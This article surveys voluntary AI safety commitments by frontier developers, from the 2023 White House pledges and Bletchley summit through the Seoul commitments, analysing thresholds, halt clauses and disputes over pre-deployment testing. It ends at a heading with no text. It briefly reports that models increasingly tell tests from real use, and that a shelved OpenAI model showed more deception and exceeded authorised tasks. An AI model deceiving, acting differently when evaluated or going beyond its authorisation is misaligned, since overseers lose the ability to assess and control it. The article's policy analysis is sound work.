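# Voluntary AI safety commitments by companies, from the Bletchley and Seoul summits to the 2026 White House accord

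## What governments ask when they ask AI developers to assess and respond to risk

In voluntary AI safety commitments, companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publicly promise to look for severe dangers in their own systems and to act on what they find. They usually do so at a government's request, and breaking a commitment carries no legal penalty of its own. The practice took its present shape in 2023, when the American and British governments each approached the leading developers. A summit in Seoul the next year added companies from Asia, the Middle East and continental Europe, and in September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed new commitments at the White House. A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of the practice into law. Most of it was still voluntary in February 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review that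 the blog barnoldlaw (2026) quotes.

### Which systems, which dangers, and why the developer

Governments direct these requests at developers of frontier AI. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. "General-purpose" excludes models that do only one thing, such as play chess. The definition has no fixed measure, so the threshold rises whenever someone builds a better model. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set a higher threshold. Its pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 could therefore meet the UK definition but fall outside these pledges.

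A severe risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. The 28 countries and the European Union that agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about both deliberate misuse and loss of control, where a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Ministers in Seoul named more specific risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. AI also causes other kinds of harm. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary of that scientific review, lists misleading information and labour market risks alongside cyberattacks. The 2023 White House pledges covered some everyday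 harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, but the central promise made in Seoul concerns severe risks.

Governments turn to the developer because it has access to a new model before anyone else, decides whether to release it, and holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said that neither the public nor government leaders could see enough of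 frontier models to assess their risks.

Waiting until release to assess a model's risks could be too late. British officials pointed out in 2023 that a dangerous model can do harm before release through theft, a leak or the company's own use of it.

Sunak acknowledged that AI developers had incentives to build the best models quickest, and said that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". His remedy was an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence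 (CAISSI). CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers, so its access to unreleased models depends largely on the companies' cooperation.

### The assess-and-respond loop

The British paper of 2023 and the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describe the same cycle of work. Biological weapons are a convenient example.

1. Name the ways in which the model could cause severe harm. In biology, the worry is that a model lowers the barrier for a person who wants a weapon and lacks the skill to make one. The developer should start before training, drawing on what earlier models could do and on what specialists expect.
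2. Test for the abilities involved. A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do; testers might check, say, whether it can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully, in order to find its weaknesses. The company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research non-profit, call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. A half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless.
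3. Compare the results with a threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model would need stronger protections: for instance, the point at which it gives a novice substantial help towards a pathogen. British officials wanted thresholds so concrete that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. They also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a fast-improving model would not overshoot the real limit before anyone acted.
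4. Apply mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk. Blocking dangerous requests guards against misuse by customers. It does nothing about a thief who copies the weights, so the developer has to secure those as well. Then it assesses the risk that remains.
5. Release, delay or stop. A model that reaches a capability threshold can still go on sale if the mitigations are good enough. If they are not, the halt commitment applies: the signatories in Seoul, meaning the companies that agreed to the text, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

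The developer repeats the cycle when circumstances change, for example when it retrains a released model or connects it to new tools. Outsiders mostly learn the results from a model card or system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its abilities, limits and safety tests.

Much of this depends on judgement. The British officials wrote of a "nascent science of AI evaluation" and doubted that anyone could define a set of tests to reliably detect every risk. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the International AI Safety Report as quoted by barnoldlaw. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release, so a good test result in 2026 is less reassuring than the same result would have been in 2023.

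Whether a model exceeds a risk threshold also depends on the baseline. Some developers and policymakers consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including from competitors' models. By that measure, a dangerous model can pass if a competitor already offers one that is just as dangerous.

OpenAI made a decision of the kind in step 5 on 28 September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The case is good evidence that a developer will hold back a commercially important model. Neither Rai's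 article nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions a threshold in OpenAI's published safety policy, so the case is much weaker evidence that a written threshold forces a developer to do so.

### Request, commitment, framework and law

Government requests, companies' public commitments, companies' own safety frameworks and statutory duties differ in who writes them and who can act when a company falls short.

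Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies, but the request was not binding. The government offered its own paper as a guide to what such policies might contain, in which it expressly declined to mandate any particular combination of measures. A company that ignored the request would have broken no promise, and ministers could only have asked again or embarrassed it in public.

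Journalists, customers, employees and the government that negotiated a voluntary commitment can all judge the company's conduct against it, but the commitment alone gives none of them the power to enforce it. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that the first White House pledges did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. That gap remained in 2026. President Trump called that year's accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reported that it had no penalties or enforcement mechanism.

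A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will assess severe risks from its models and respond to them. In Seoul, companies committed to publish a framework and follow it, but each company sets its own thresholds, tests and mitigations. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. Day-to-day enforcement therefore falls to each company's own managers and board. Outsiders can identify a breach only where the wording is precise, and often it is not. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether the companies had kept them.

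A statutory duty applies whether or not the company agreed to it, and a public authority can enforce it. Under the European Union's AI Act, that authority is the European Commission, whose enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing by the think tank BISI. Legislators have begun to build on the companies' frameworks, so the same document can be voluntary in one country and part of a legal obligation in another.

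### Why governments asked first

The Biden administration justified voluntary commitments mainly on the grounds that companies could act before regulation was ready. It called the July 2023 pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them in force until regulation covered the same issues. When eight more companies joined in September, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again presented the pledges as steps that companies could take "now" while officials worked on rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) likewise told the law firm's clients that enforceable requirements would take time to legislate, and that the pledges provided some accountability in the meantime.

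Sunak argued for holding back more on principle. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" because it had a presumption in favour of innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. The government also lacked people who could examine a frontier model for themselves, and he had put £100 million into a taskforce to recruit them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the British habit of waiting, and of regulating particular uses of AI through existing regulators, back to the late 2010s, before Sunak's government.

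Fear of driving companies away is harder to document because ministers seldom admit to it, but Britain had reason to worry. Ritchie and colleagues observe that it has neither the United States' direct influence over the AI industry nor the European Union's power to shape markets. In his speech, Sunak boasted that the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters and had given his government privileged access to their models. Britain depended on the companies' goodwill for both, which gave it reason to make requests rather than demands.

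In 2023 there was no accepted way to measure how dangerous a model was, so neither government had an agreed test to put into a law forbidding the release of models above a certain level of danger. The White House described safety evaluation, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

On the day of Sunak's speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023) that the idea that AI was too poorly understood to regulate was "overly bleak" and ignored years of research into how AI works and what risks it poses. He was partly right. Uncertainty over where a biological-weapons threshold should lie is a good reason to keep that threshold out of a statute, but developers can be required to test their models, report what they find and let a government body look without anyone knowing where the threshold is. Even supporters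 of the voluntary route expected law to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul promises in the UK government's announcement but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Summits and pledges, 2023 to 2027

Governments have gathered many of these promises around a series of international summits. Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul signatories shortly before the Paris summit, raising their number from sixteen to twenty (MLex, 2025). The New Delhi dates below come from Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The Swiss government has since set the place and date of the fifth summit (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

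| Date | Event | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House pledges | Seven companies make promises on safety, security and trust; eight more join in September |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit, United Kingdom | Governments issue a joint declaration on frontier risks; Britain asks developers to publish safety policies |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit, South Korea | Sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
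| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit, France | Deadline for the frameworks promised in Seoul |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi summit, India | Fourth summit in the series |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Leaders of six companies agree to internal controls and outside audits |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva summit, Switzerland | Fifth summit, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

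## 2023: the White House pledges and the Bletchley safety policies

Seven companies made the first set of promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, singled out the explicit focus on frontier models as the notable feature of the announcement. In the text that the White House published, the companies committed to eight things:

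1. Red-team new models, with independent experts as well as staff. Testers should look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at cyberattacks, at what a model can do with tools and physical systems, at whether it can copy itself, and at bias.
2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Guard unreleased model weights, by limiting access to staff who need it, storing the weights securely and watching for insider threats.
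4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, and tools to check whether a company's own system made a given item.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
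8. Develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a report or opened a bounty programme, but almost any company with a research department could claim to have kept the seventh and eighth commitments. This made it harder for researchers to score the signatories later.

A more serious weakness is that the companies promised much more about assessing risks than about responding to them. A company could red-team a model, find that it gave real help to weapon makers, report as much of this as it could responsibly disclose, and release the model anyway without breaking any specific promise. Doing so would, however, fit poorly with the general undertaking to "proactively manage" AI's risks. The companies also set no deadline for the tests. The White House's September summary of the pledges described testing "before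 their release", but the companies had agreed to a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases" without specifying when the tests would take place.

### Which models the pledges covered

Five of the eight commitments (red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarks and public reports) apply only to models covered by a scope clause. In July the clause covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and its rivals as examples of that frontier.

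Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Few of them were trying to build the world's most powerful general model, so under the July wording a company like Salesforce or Adobe could have signed without ever having to test a model. This is probably why the scope changed. Under the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), each company measures a new model against the most advanced one it has produced itself.

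| Hypothetical release in late 2023 | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| A model stronger than anything on the market and anything its maker has built | In scope | In scope |
| A trailing company's best model so far, still weaker than GPT-4 | Out of scope | In scope |
| A smaller, cheaper version of a model already on sale | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A specialist biology model, weaker overall than GPT-4 and than its maker's main model | Out of scope | Out of scope |
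| A model stronger than anything on the market, from a company that has a still stronger one it has not released | In scope | Out of scope |

The last row depends on reading "produced" literally, to include unreleased models. On that reading, the September wording, which looks stricter, lets a company with a powerful unreleased model release a slightly weaker one without testing it. The omission of the biology model is more troubling, because overall power is a rough guide to danger and a system that is mediocre at most things could still be very good at helping someone make a pathogen.

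"Current" is also ambiguous, because neither text specifies whether it refers to the day of signing or the day of release. If it refers to the day of signing, the July threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, and nearly every ambitious later model exceeds it. If it refers to the day of release, only models that surpass all earlier ones count.

The September signatories also made softer commitments. They would red-team and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The second qualifier reasonably excuses an image generator from tests for chemical weapons. But the company decides which dangers are relevant, and tests of a general-purpose model are partly meant to find that out.

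Senator Mark Warner wrote to companies that the July pledges were an important improvement but needed additions. He wanted licensing terms and post-release monitoring to prevent the worst abuses, including nonconsensual sexual images and help with malicious hacking or biological and chemical agents.

Apple joined on 26 July 2024, bringing the number of signatories to sixteen, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), called the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden had already used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety measures to the government. The order identified those models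 by the computing power used to train them, which a company can calculate before it knows how capable a model will be. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the voluntary pledges remained.

### The British request and its nine areas

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, dated 27 October, lists six companies that did so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection followed, which meant that all seven companies that had signed the White House pledges in July had responded, with DeepMind responding for Google. Also on 27 October, the government published its own paper of possible safety practices, which it called a "potential menu".

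The government asked each company about nine areas. Six came from the July pledges: evaluations and red-teaming, reporting and information sharing, security, a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, marks on AI-generated material, and research on risks. The government added responsible capability scaling, the prevention and monitoring of misuse, and controls on training data. To address misuse, a company would monitor how people use a released model and prepare for the worst cases, which was close to what Warner had wanted. At an earlier stage, a developer would search its training data and remove whatever is likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

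Even in the six borrowed areas, the UK government suggested much more than the companies had promised in Washington. The White House text mentions "independent domain experts" without specifying what they would need. The British menu lists enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model (to train it further for a purpose), and a version with its safety measures removed. Experts would need that version because tests of the protected one reveal little about what a thief or a determined user could do once the safeguards were gone. Officials also proposed that companies report to governments on particular models before and during training, and before release.

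Responsible capability scaling was the most ambitious of the nine. It is the cycle of tests, thresholds and mitigations described earlier, and the menu describes what a company should do when a model reaches a threshold. For example, a company might expect its next model to be very good at finding software flaws. Before training starts, it would set a threshold, such as a significant increase in the risk of cyberattacks, and choose the mitigations it would need if the model reached that threshold.

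If tests halfway through training show that the model has reached the threshold, the company reports this to the government, along with what it plans to do. If the agreed mitigations are in place, training can continue, but the company reassesses the remaining risk because the measures it chose in advance may be too weak. It reports to the government again before release. If the mitigations are not in place, the company should be ready to pause training. If a model is already on sale, the company should be ready to restrict access, and officials advised companies to warn customers beforehand that this could happen.

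The officials advised companies to release models in stages, starting with small or reversible steps. Use inside the company is easier to reverse than a public service, and a service run on the company's own computers is easier to reverse than publishing the weights, which nobody can recall. The officials also wanted the board to approve the policy, outsiders to verify that the company was following it, and named individuals to answer for the main decisions.

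Under the safety policies, a company chose the consequence of a bad test result before it knew the result and before it had a product to defend. The White House commitments had no equivalent. However, companies would only "prepare" to pause, they would set the thresholds themselves, and the document was not binding.

### How the companies answered

Anthropic could answer the scaling question most easily because it had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy the month before. OpenAI was still writing its equivalent, which it named the Risk-Informed Development Policy on the grounds that better algorithms can make a model far more capable without making it much larger. The difference matters because a company that runs its safety checks only when it scales up would miss such a jump. Nobody could yet compare the two companies' thresholds because OpenAI's policy was unfinished.

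Google DeepMind relied on Google's security record, describing the teams and infrastructure that protect all Google products. A young company like Anthropic could not match that record. Google DeepMind also listed help with assembling a biological weapon among the incidents it had to prepare for. Its answer on monitoring was weaker. Asked how it would notice someone using a model to do harm, it discussed AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and described using the logs to count the benefits to researchers. Meta, which releases model weights for anyone to download, defended open release and disputed parts of the request. Its business model plainly conflicted with the advice to begin with reversible steps.

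Several people ranked the answers within days. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI escaping human control, put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI, followed by DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Matthew Gray, who read the documents more closely for the same review, rated Anthropic and OpenAI about equal and otherwise gave the same order. Reviewers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge judged only whether each policy met the government's requirements. They ranked Anthropic well ahead, with DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI roughly level behind it, then Amazon and then Meta.

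### Soares's objection, and the case for asking anyway

Soares thought most of the nine requests were sound, but that none of the policies he had read came close to adequate. Unlike the government, he held that any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans already carried an unacceptable risk, so no company could scale "responsibly". A reader who rejects that premise has little reason to accept his overall verdict on the policies, but two of his more specific complaints do not depend on it.

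Soares said that independent risk assessment was missing. The British menu did recommend outside evaluators and independent audits, so his claim is too strong if taken literally. But the evaluators would test a model, and the auditors would check whether a company was following its own policy. Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much danger each company's work posed to the public, and he thought those estimates should help decide whether a company could continue at all. The British request included nothing close to this, so a company could have answered all nine questions perfectly without anyone outside it estimating the risk.

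Soares also saw no sign that governments had a plan for the other companies if tests showed that the leading ones could not safely go further. Without such a plan, a pause by the leaders would gain little time if smaller groups were not far behind, and no company's safety policy could supply one.

The government made more modest claims for the exercise. Ian Hogarth, who chaired its Frontier AI Taskforce, called greater transparency about the policies "a first step towards providing assurance". A week after the summit, Donelan told the Commons that publication would bring "a race to the top", according to the transcript republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

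The rankings are decent evidence for Hogarth's view. Reviewers with very different standards all put Anthropic first or level with first, Amazon fifth and Meta last, which would have been very unlikely if each company had chosen its own questions. The rankings are much weaker evidence of safety, because the reviewers were mostly grading what the companies had written. Gray noticed this problem himself when one company offered up to $15,000 for a reported flaw and another up to $20,000, and he did not know whether the difference meant anything. He thought that judging the companies properly would require looking at their track records. Publication encouraged a race to the top by giving the lowest-ranked companies a reason to improve, but it imposed no penalty on those that stayed at the bottom.

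### What governments and developers agreed at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 is an agreement among governments, and no company signed it. The governments affirmed that frontier AI developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and other appropriate measures. The governments also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. The Declaration contains no deadlines, thresholds or requests for access to models.

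A smaller meeting on the second day discussed testing and produced a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the European Union took part, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China, which had signed the Declaration the day before, did not take part. The participants acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and they made developers responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in making sure outsiders also evaluate models, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of this work.

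No company commits in the statement to handing over a model. The statement also makes the government of the country where a model is developed mainly responsible for arranging outside evaluations, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta means the United States. Britain could point to a general reservation about every government's duty to protect its own citizens, and to hopes of cooperation.

British ministers described a firmer arrangement. In June 2023, Sunak had announced that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, although The Next Web could not establish what they had agreed to share (*UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword*, 2023). On the day of the testing statement, he repeated his claim of "privileged access" and said the institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models before release.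 UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the arrangement was voluntary or binding. In her Commons statement a week later, Donelan listed agreement on "the pre-deployment testing of models" among the summit's achievements.

### The dispute over early access

In February 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment, but did not say whose. On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether the institute had received the models that developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had changed anything at its request. She replied that testing was happening before and after deployment, in line with the agreement, but would not name models because the information was "highly commercially sensitive" (Parallel Parliament,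 *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. The following month, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed the report in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), with the caveat "if true". The committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, any changes that developers had made or refused to make, and any models the institute had been unable to get. It said that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley and that the government should name the company responsible. Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had tested all the models it had been promised but received no reply, according to *Next UK government must be prepared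 to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

Others repeated the claim without the qualifier "if true". The AI Safety Newsletter wrote that three companies had failed to share their models and that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it first. It also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

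The best defence of the companies was that they had never promised to submit future models. In *RobertM's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, RobertM looked for the agreement that Politico and other outlets had described. He found the chair's statement and pointed out that no company makes that commitment in it. He warned that attacking companies for breaking promises they never made would weaken their incentive to keep real ones. One person replied that the companies must have known that officials and others believed they had made a commitment, and had some duty to correct that belief. Another had heard privately, from people at the institute and at one of the companies, that Politico was wrong and DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early.

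RobertM is right about the text. Unless a private agreement comes to light, nobody can show that a company broke its word. The reply about the companies' silence is also a strong one, because ministers were telling Parliament that an agreement existed and the companies could have denied it. It is harder to judge whether Politico had its facts right. The institute's announcement in February does not contradict the report, since the announcement would have been true even if the institute had early access only to DeepMind's models. The results that the institute released in May don't settle the question either, because according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* they come from models that were already public. The only public sources for the claim that other developers were sharing models are unnamed.

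Access seems to have widened afterwards. According to Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024), the institute had tested sixteen models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI, and officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because of the quality of its work. That total does not separate tests before release from tests after it. A year later the total was over thirty, according to the minister Kanishka Narayan. He confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the institute tested models both before and after deployment, "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. His party, Labour, had promised during the Bletchley summit to make independent testing before release compulsory.

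The secrecy has also lasted. In January 2026 an MP noted that DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it tests, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government went a little further in a Commons debate in May, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Asked about Anthropic, it replied that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos. "Engaged" could mean anything from a meeting to a full test of an unprotected model.

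## May 2024: what the Seoul commitments say, clause by clause

Britain and South Korea opened the second AI summit on 21 May 2024 and announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the same day. Sixteen organisations promised to set out in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The White House pledges contained neither promise, and Britain's 2023 menu of safety practices had only advised companies to be ready to pause.

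### Who signed, and the one deadline

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its list, as MLex reported.

| Home country | First signatories, May 2024 | Joined February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic AI, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
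| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Nine of the first sixteen companies had already signed the White House pledges. G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu had not, although Mistral and xAI had taken part in the testing meeting at Bletchley.

The only promise with a deadline was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which began in France on 10 February 2025. The last four companies to sign did so three days before the summit, so if the same deadline applied to them, they needed to have a framework almost ready. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

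### Which models count, and the practices already in use

A footnote limits the commitments to frontier models. If it is read literally, a signatory whose best model is well behind the leaders' has to publish a framework but has no model to apply it to. The White House's September 2023 wording had avoided this problem, but in Seoul the governments went back to measuring models against the whole industry.

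The signatories also affirm, before the numbered paragraphs, that they will "implement current best practices". The practices listed nearly match the eight White House promises, from red-teaming and securing model weights to research on societal risks. The list therefore added little for the nine companies that had already made those promises, but a good deal for the other seven.

Red-teaming is now for "severe and novel threats", whereas the Washington list included bias. Companies will only "work toward" information sharing, and they do not say with whom. Later in the text, they promise to be open about how they carry out the numbered paragraphs, but that promise does not cover this list, so it would not require a signatory to report closing its bounty programme.

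### Paragraphs I to III: assessment, thresholds and mitigations

The eight numbered paragraphs serve three outcomes: managing risk (I to V), being accountable for it (VI) and being transparent to outsiders (VII and VIII). The text uses "will" for the main action in each paragraph, but "should" for many of the details that would let an outsider check whether companies have done it.

Paragraph I commits a company to assessing the risks of its frontier models before it deploys them. The White House pledges had left that timing open. The best evidence of compliance would be a dated report of test results, published no later than the model. The company also commits to assessing risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate", so one that tests nothing until the model is finished can argue that earlier tests were not appropriate. Companies should also consider the results of tests by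 independent evaluators or governments "as appropriate", but they do not promise to commission any.

A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, regretted that the commitments contained nothing on internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model, perhaps to help build the next one. The commitments use the word "deploying", which might include internal use, but do not define it.

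Under paragraph II, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It then checks whether a model has crossed them and, if not, how close it is. An outsider can easily see whether the company has published thresholds, along with the explanation and specific examples that it "should" provide, but can less easily judge whether the thresholds are any good. The signatories did not agree on a list of severe risks or on a threshold for any of them. Companies should take input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", an undefined term, and from their home governments "as appropriate".

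Thresholds should also align with international agreements that the company's home government has joined. For biology, the obvious one is the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which ministers in Seoul cited the next day. But diplomats wrote the convention in the 1970s to stop states from making such weapons, and it doesn't specify a level of AI capability that a company could use as a threshold.

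A second footnote lets companies base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. The most exact thresholds are numerical risk limits like those in aviation. The American regulator's limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion held around the Paris summit. AI developers have few past incidents from which to calculate such a figure, and many use capability thresholds instead because they can test for them. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and that a capability threshold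 can conceal a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. A company can therefore satisfy the footnote without stating what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

Paragraph III commits each company to "articulate" how it will choose and apply mitigations, including changes to the model's behaviour and security for unreleased weights. A clear written plan is enough to comply, even if the measures later turn out to be weak. The security measures no longer apply once weights are public, so for developers that publish their weights, managing risk depends almost entirely on the decision to release. One such developer is the Technology Innovation Institute, whose chief executive said in the UK government's announcement that it was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

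### Paragraph IV: the halt commitment

Paragraph IV drew the most praise of any part of the text. Under it, a company sets out the processes it "intends" to follow when a model reaches a threshold. Those processes allow it to continue developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after mitigation, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot apply mitigations that keep the risk below the threshold.

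The company judges the residual risk against the threshold it set for itself under paragraph II. No regulator, safety institute or auditor has to agree. The judgement can be a forecast, because it concerns whether the risk *would* stay below the threshold. A company could keep training a model that had already reached a threshold, on the grounds that its planned safeguards would be good enough by release. It could also argue that the extreme case had not arrived, since not having found adequate mitigations yet is different from being unable to apply any.

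The commitment covers development as well as release. Donelan, in the UK government's closing announcement, described it more narrowly as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". The text does not require a company that halts to tell its government, delete the weights or withdraw an earlier model with the same problem. It also does not specify how long a halt lasts. Yoshua Bengio took it to last until the company could make the model safe, which is the natural reading.

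The commitments make no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. A company that wanted one could write it into its thresholds from the start by measuring marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what rival models already make possible. Thresholds may rest on any "relevant risk factors", and the capabilities of rival models are arguably one of those.

A sentence near the top of the document allows further change, saying that because the science is developing, the companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided that they give their reasons in public updates. This could mean that a company may change only how it carries out the eight paragraphs, or that it may change the paragraphs themselves and only the three outcomes are permanent. The wording favours the second reading, because it refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs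 I-VIII". On that reading, a signatory could raise a threshold, or even drop the promise to halt in paragraph IV, without giving notice or obtaining anyone's consent, and still comply with the text as long as it explained why. The sentence implies that the reasons should be scientific, but it does not exclude commercial ones.

That leaves fairly little that a company could plainly break. It would plainly break the halt commitment if it released a model it had assessed as above its own threshold, without first announcing a change of approach. Outsiders could prove this only if the company published the assessment or somebody leaked it.

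### Paragraphs V to VIII: resources, accountability and openness

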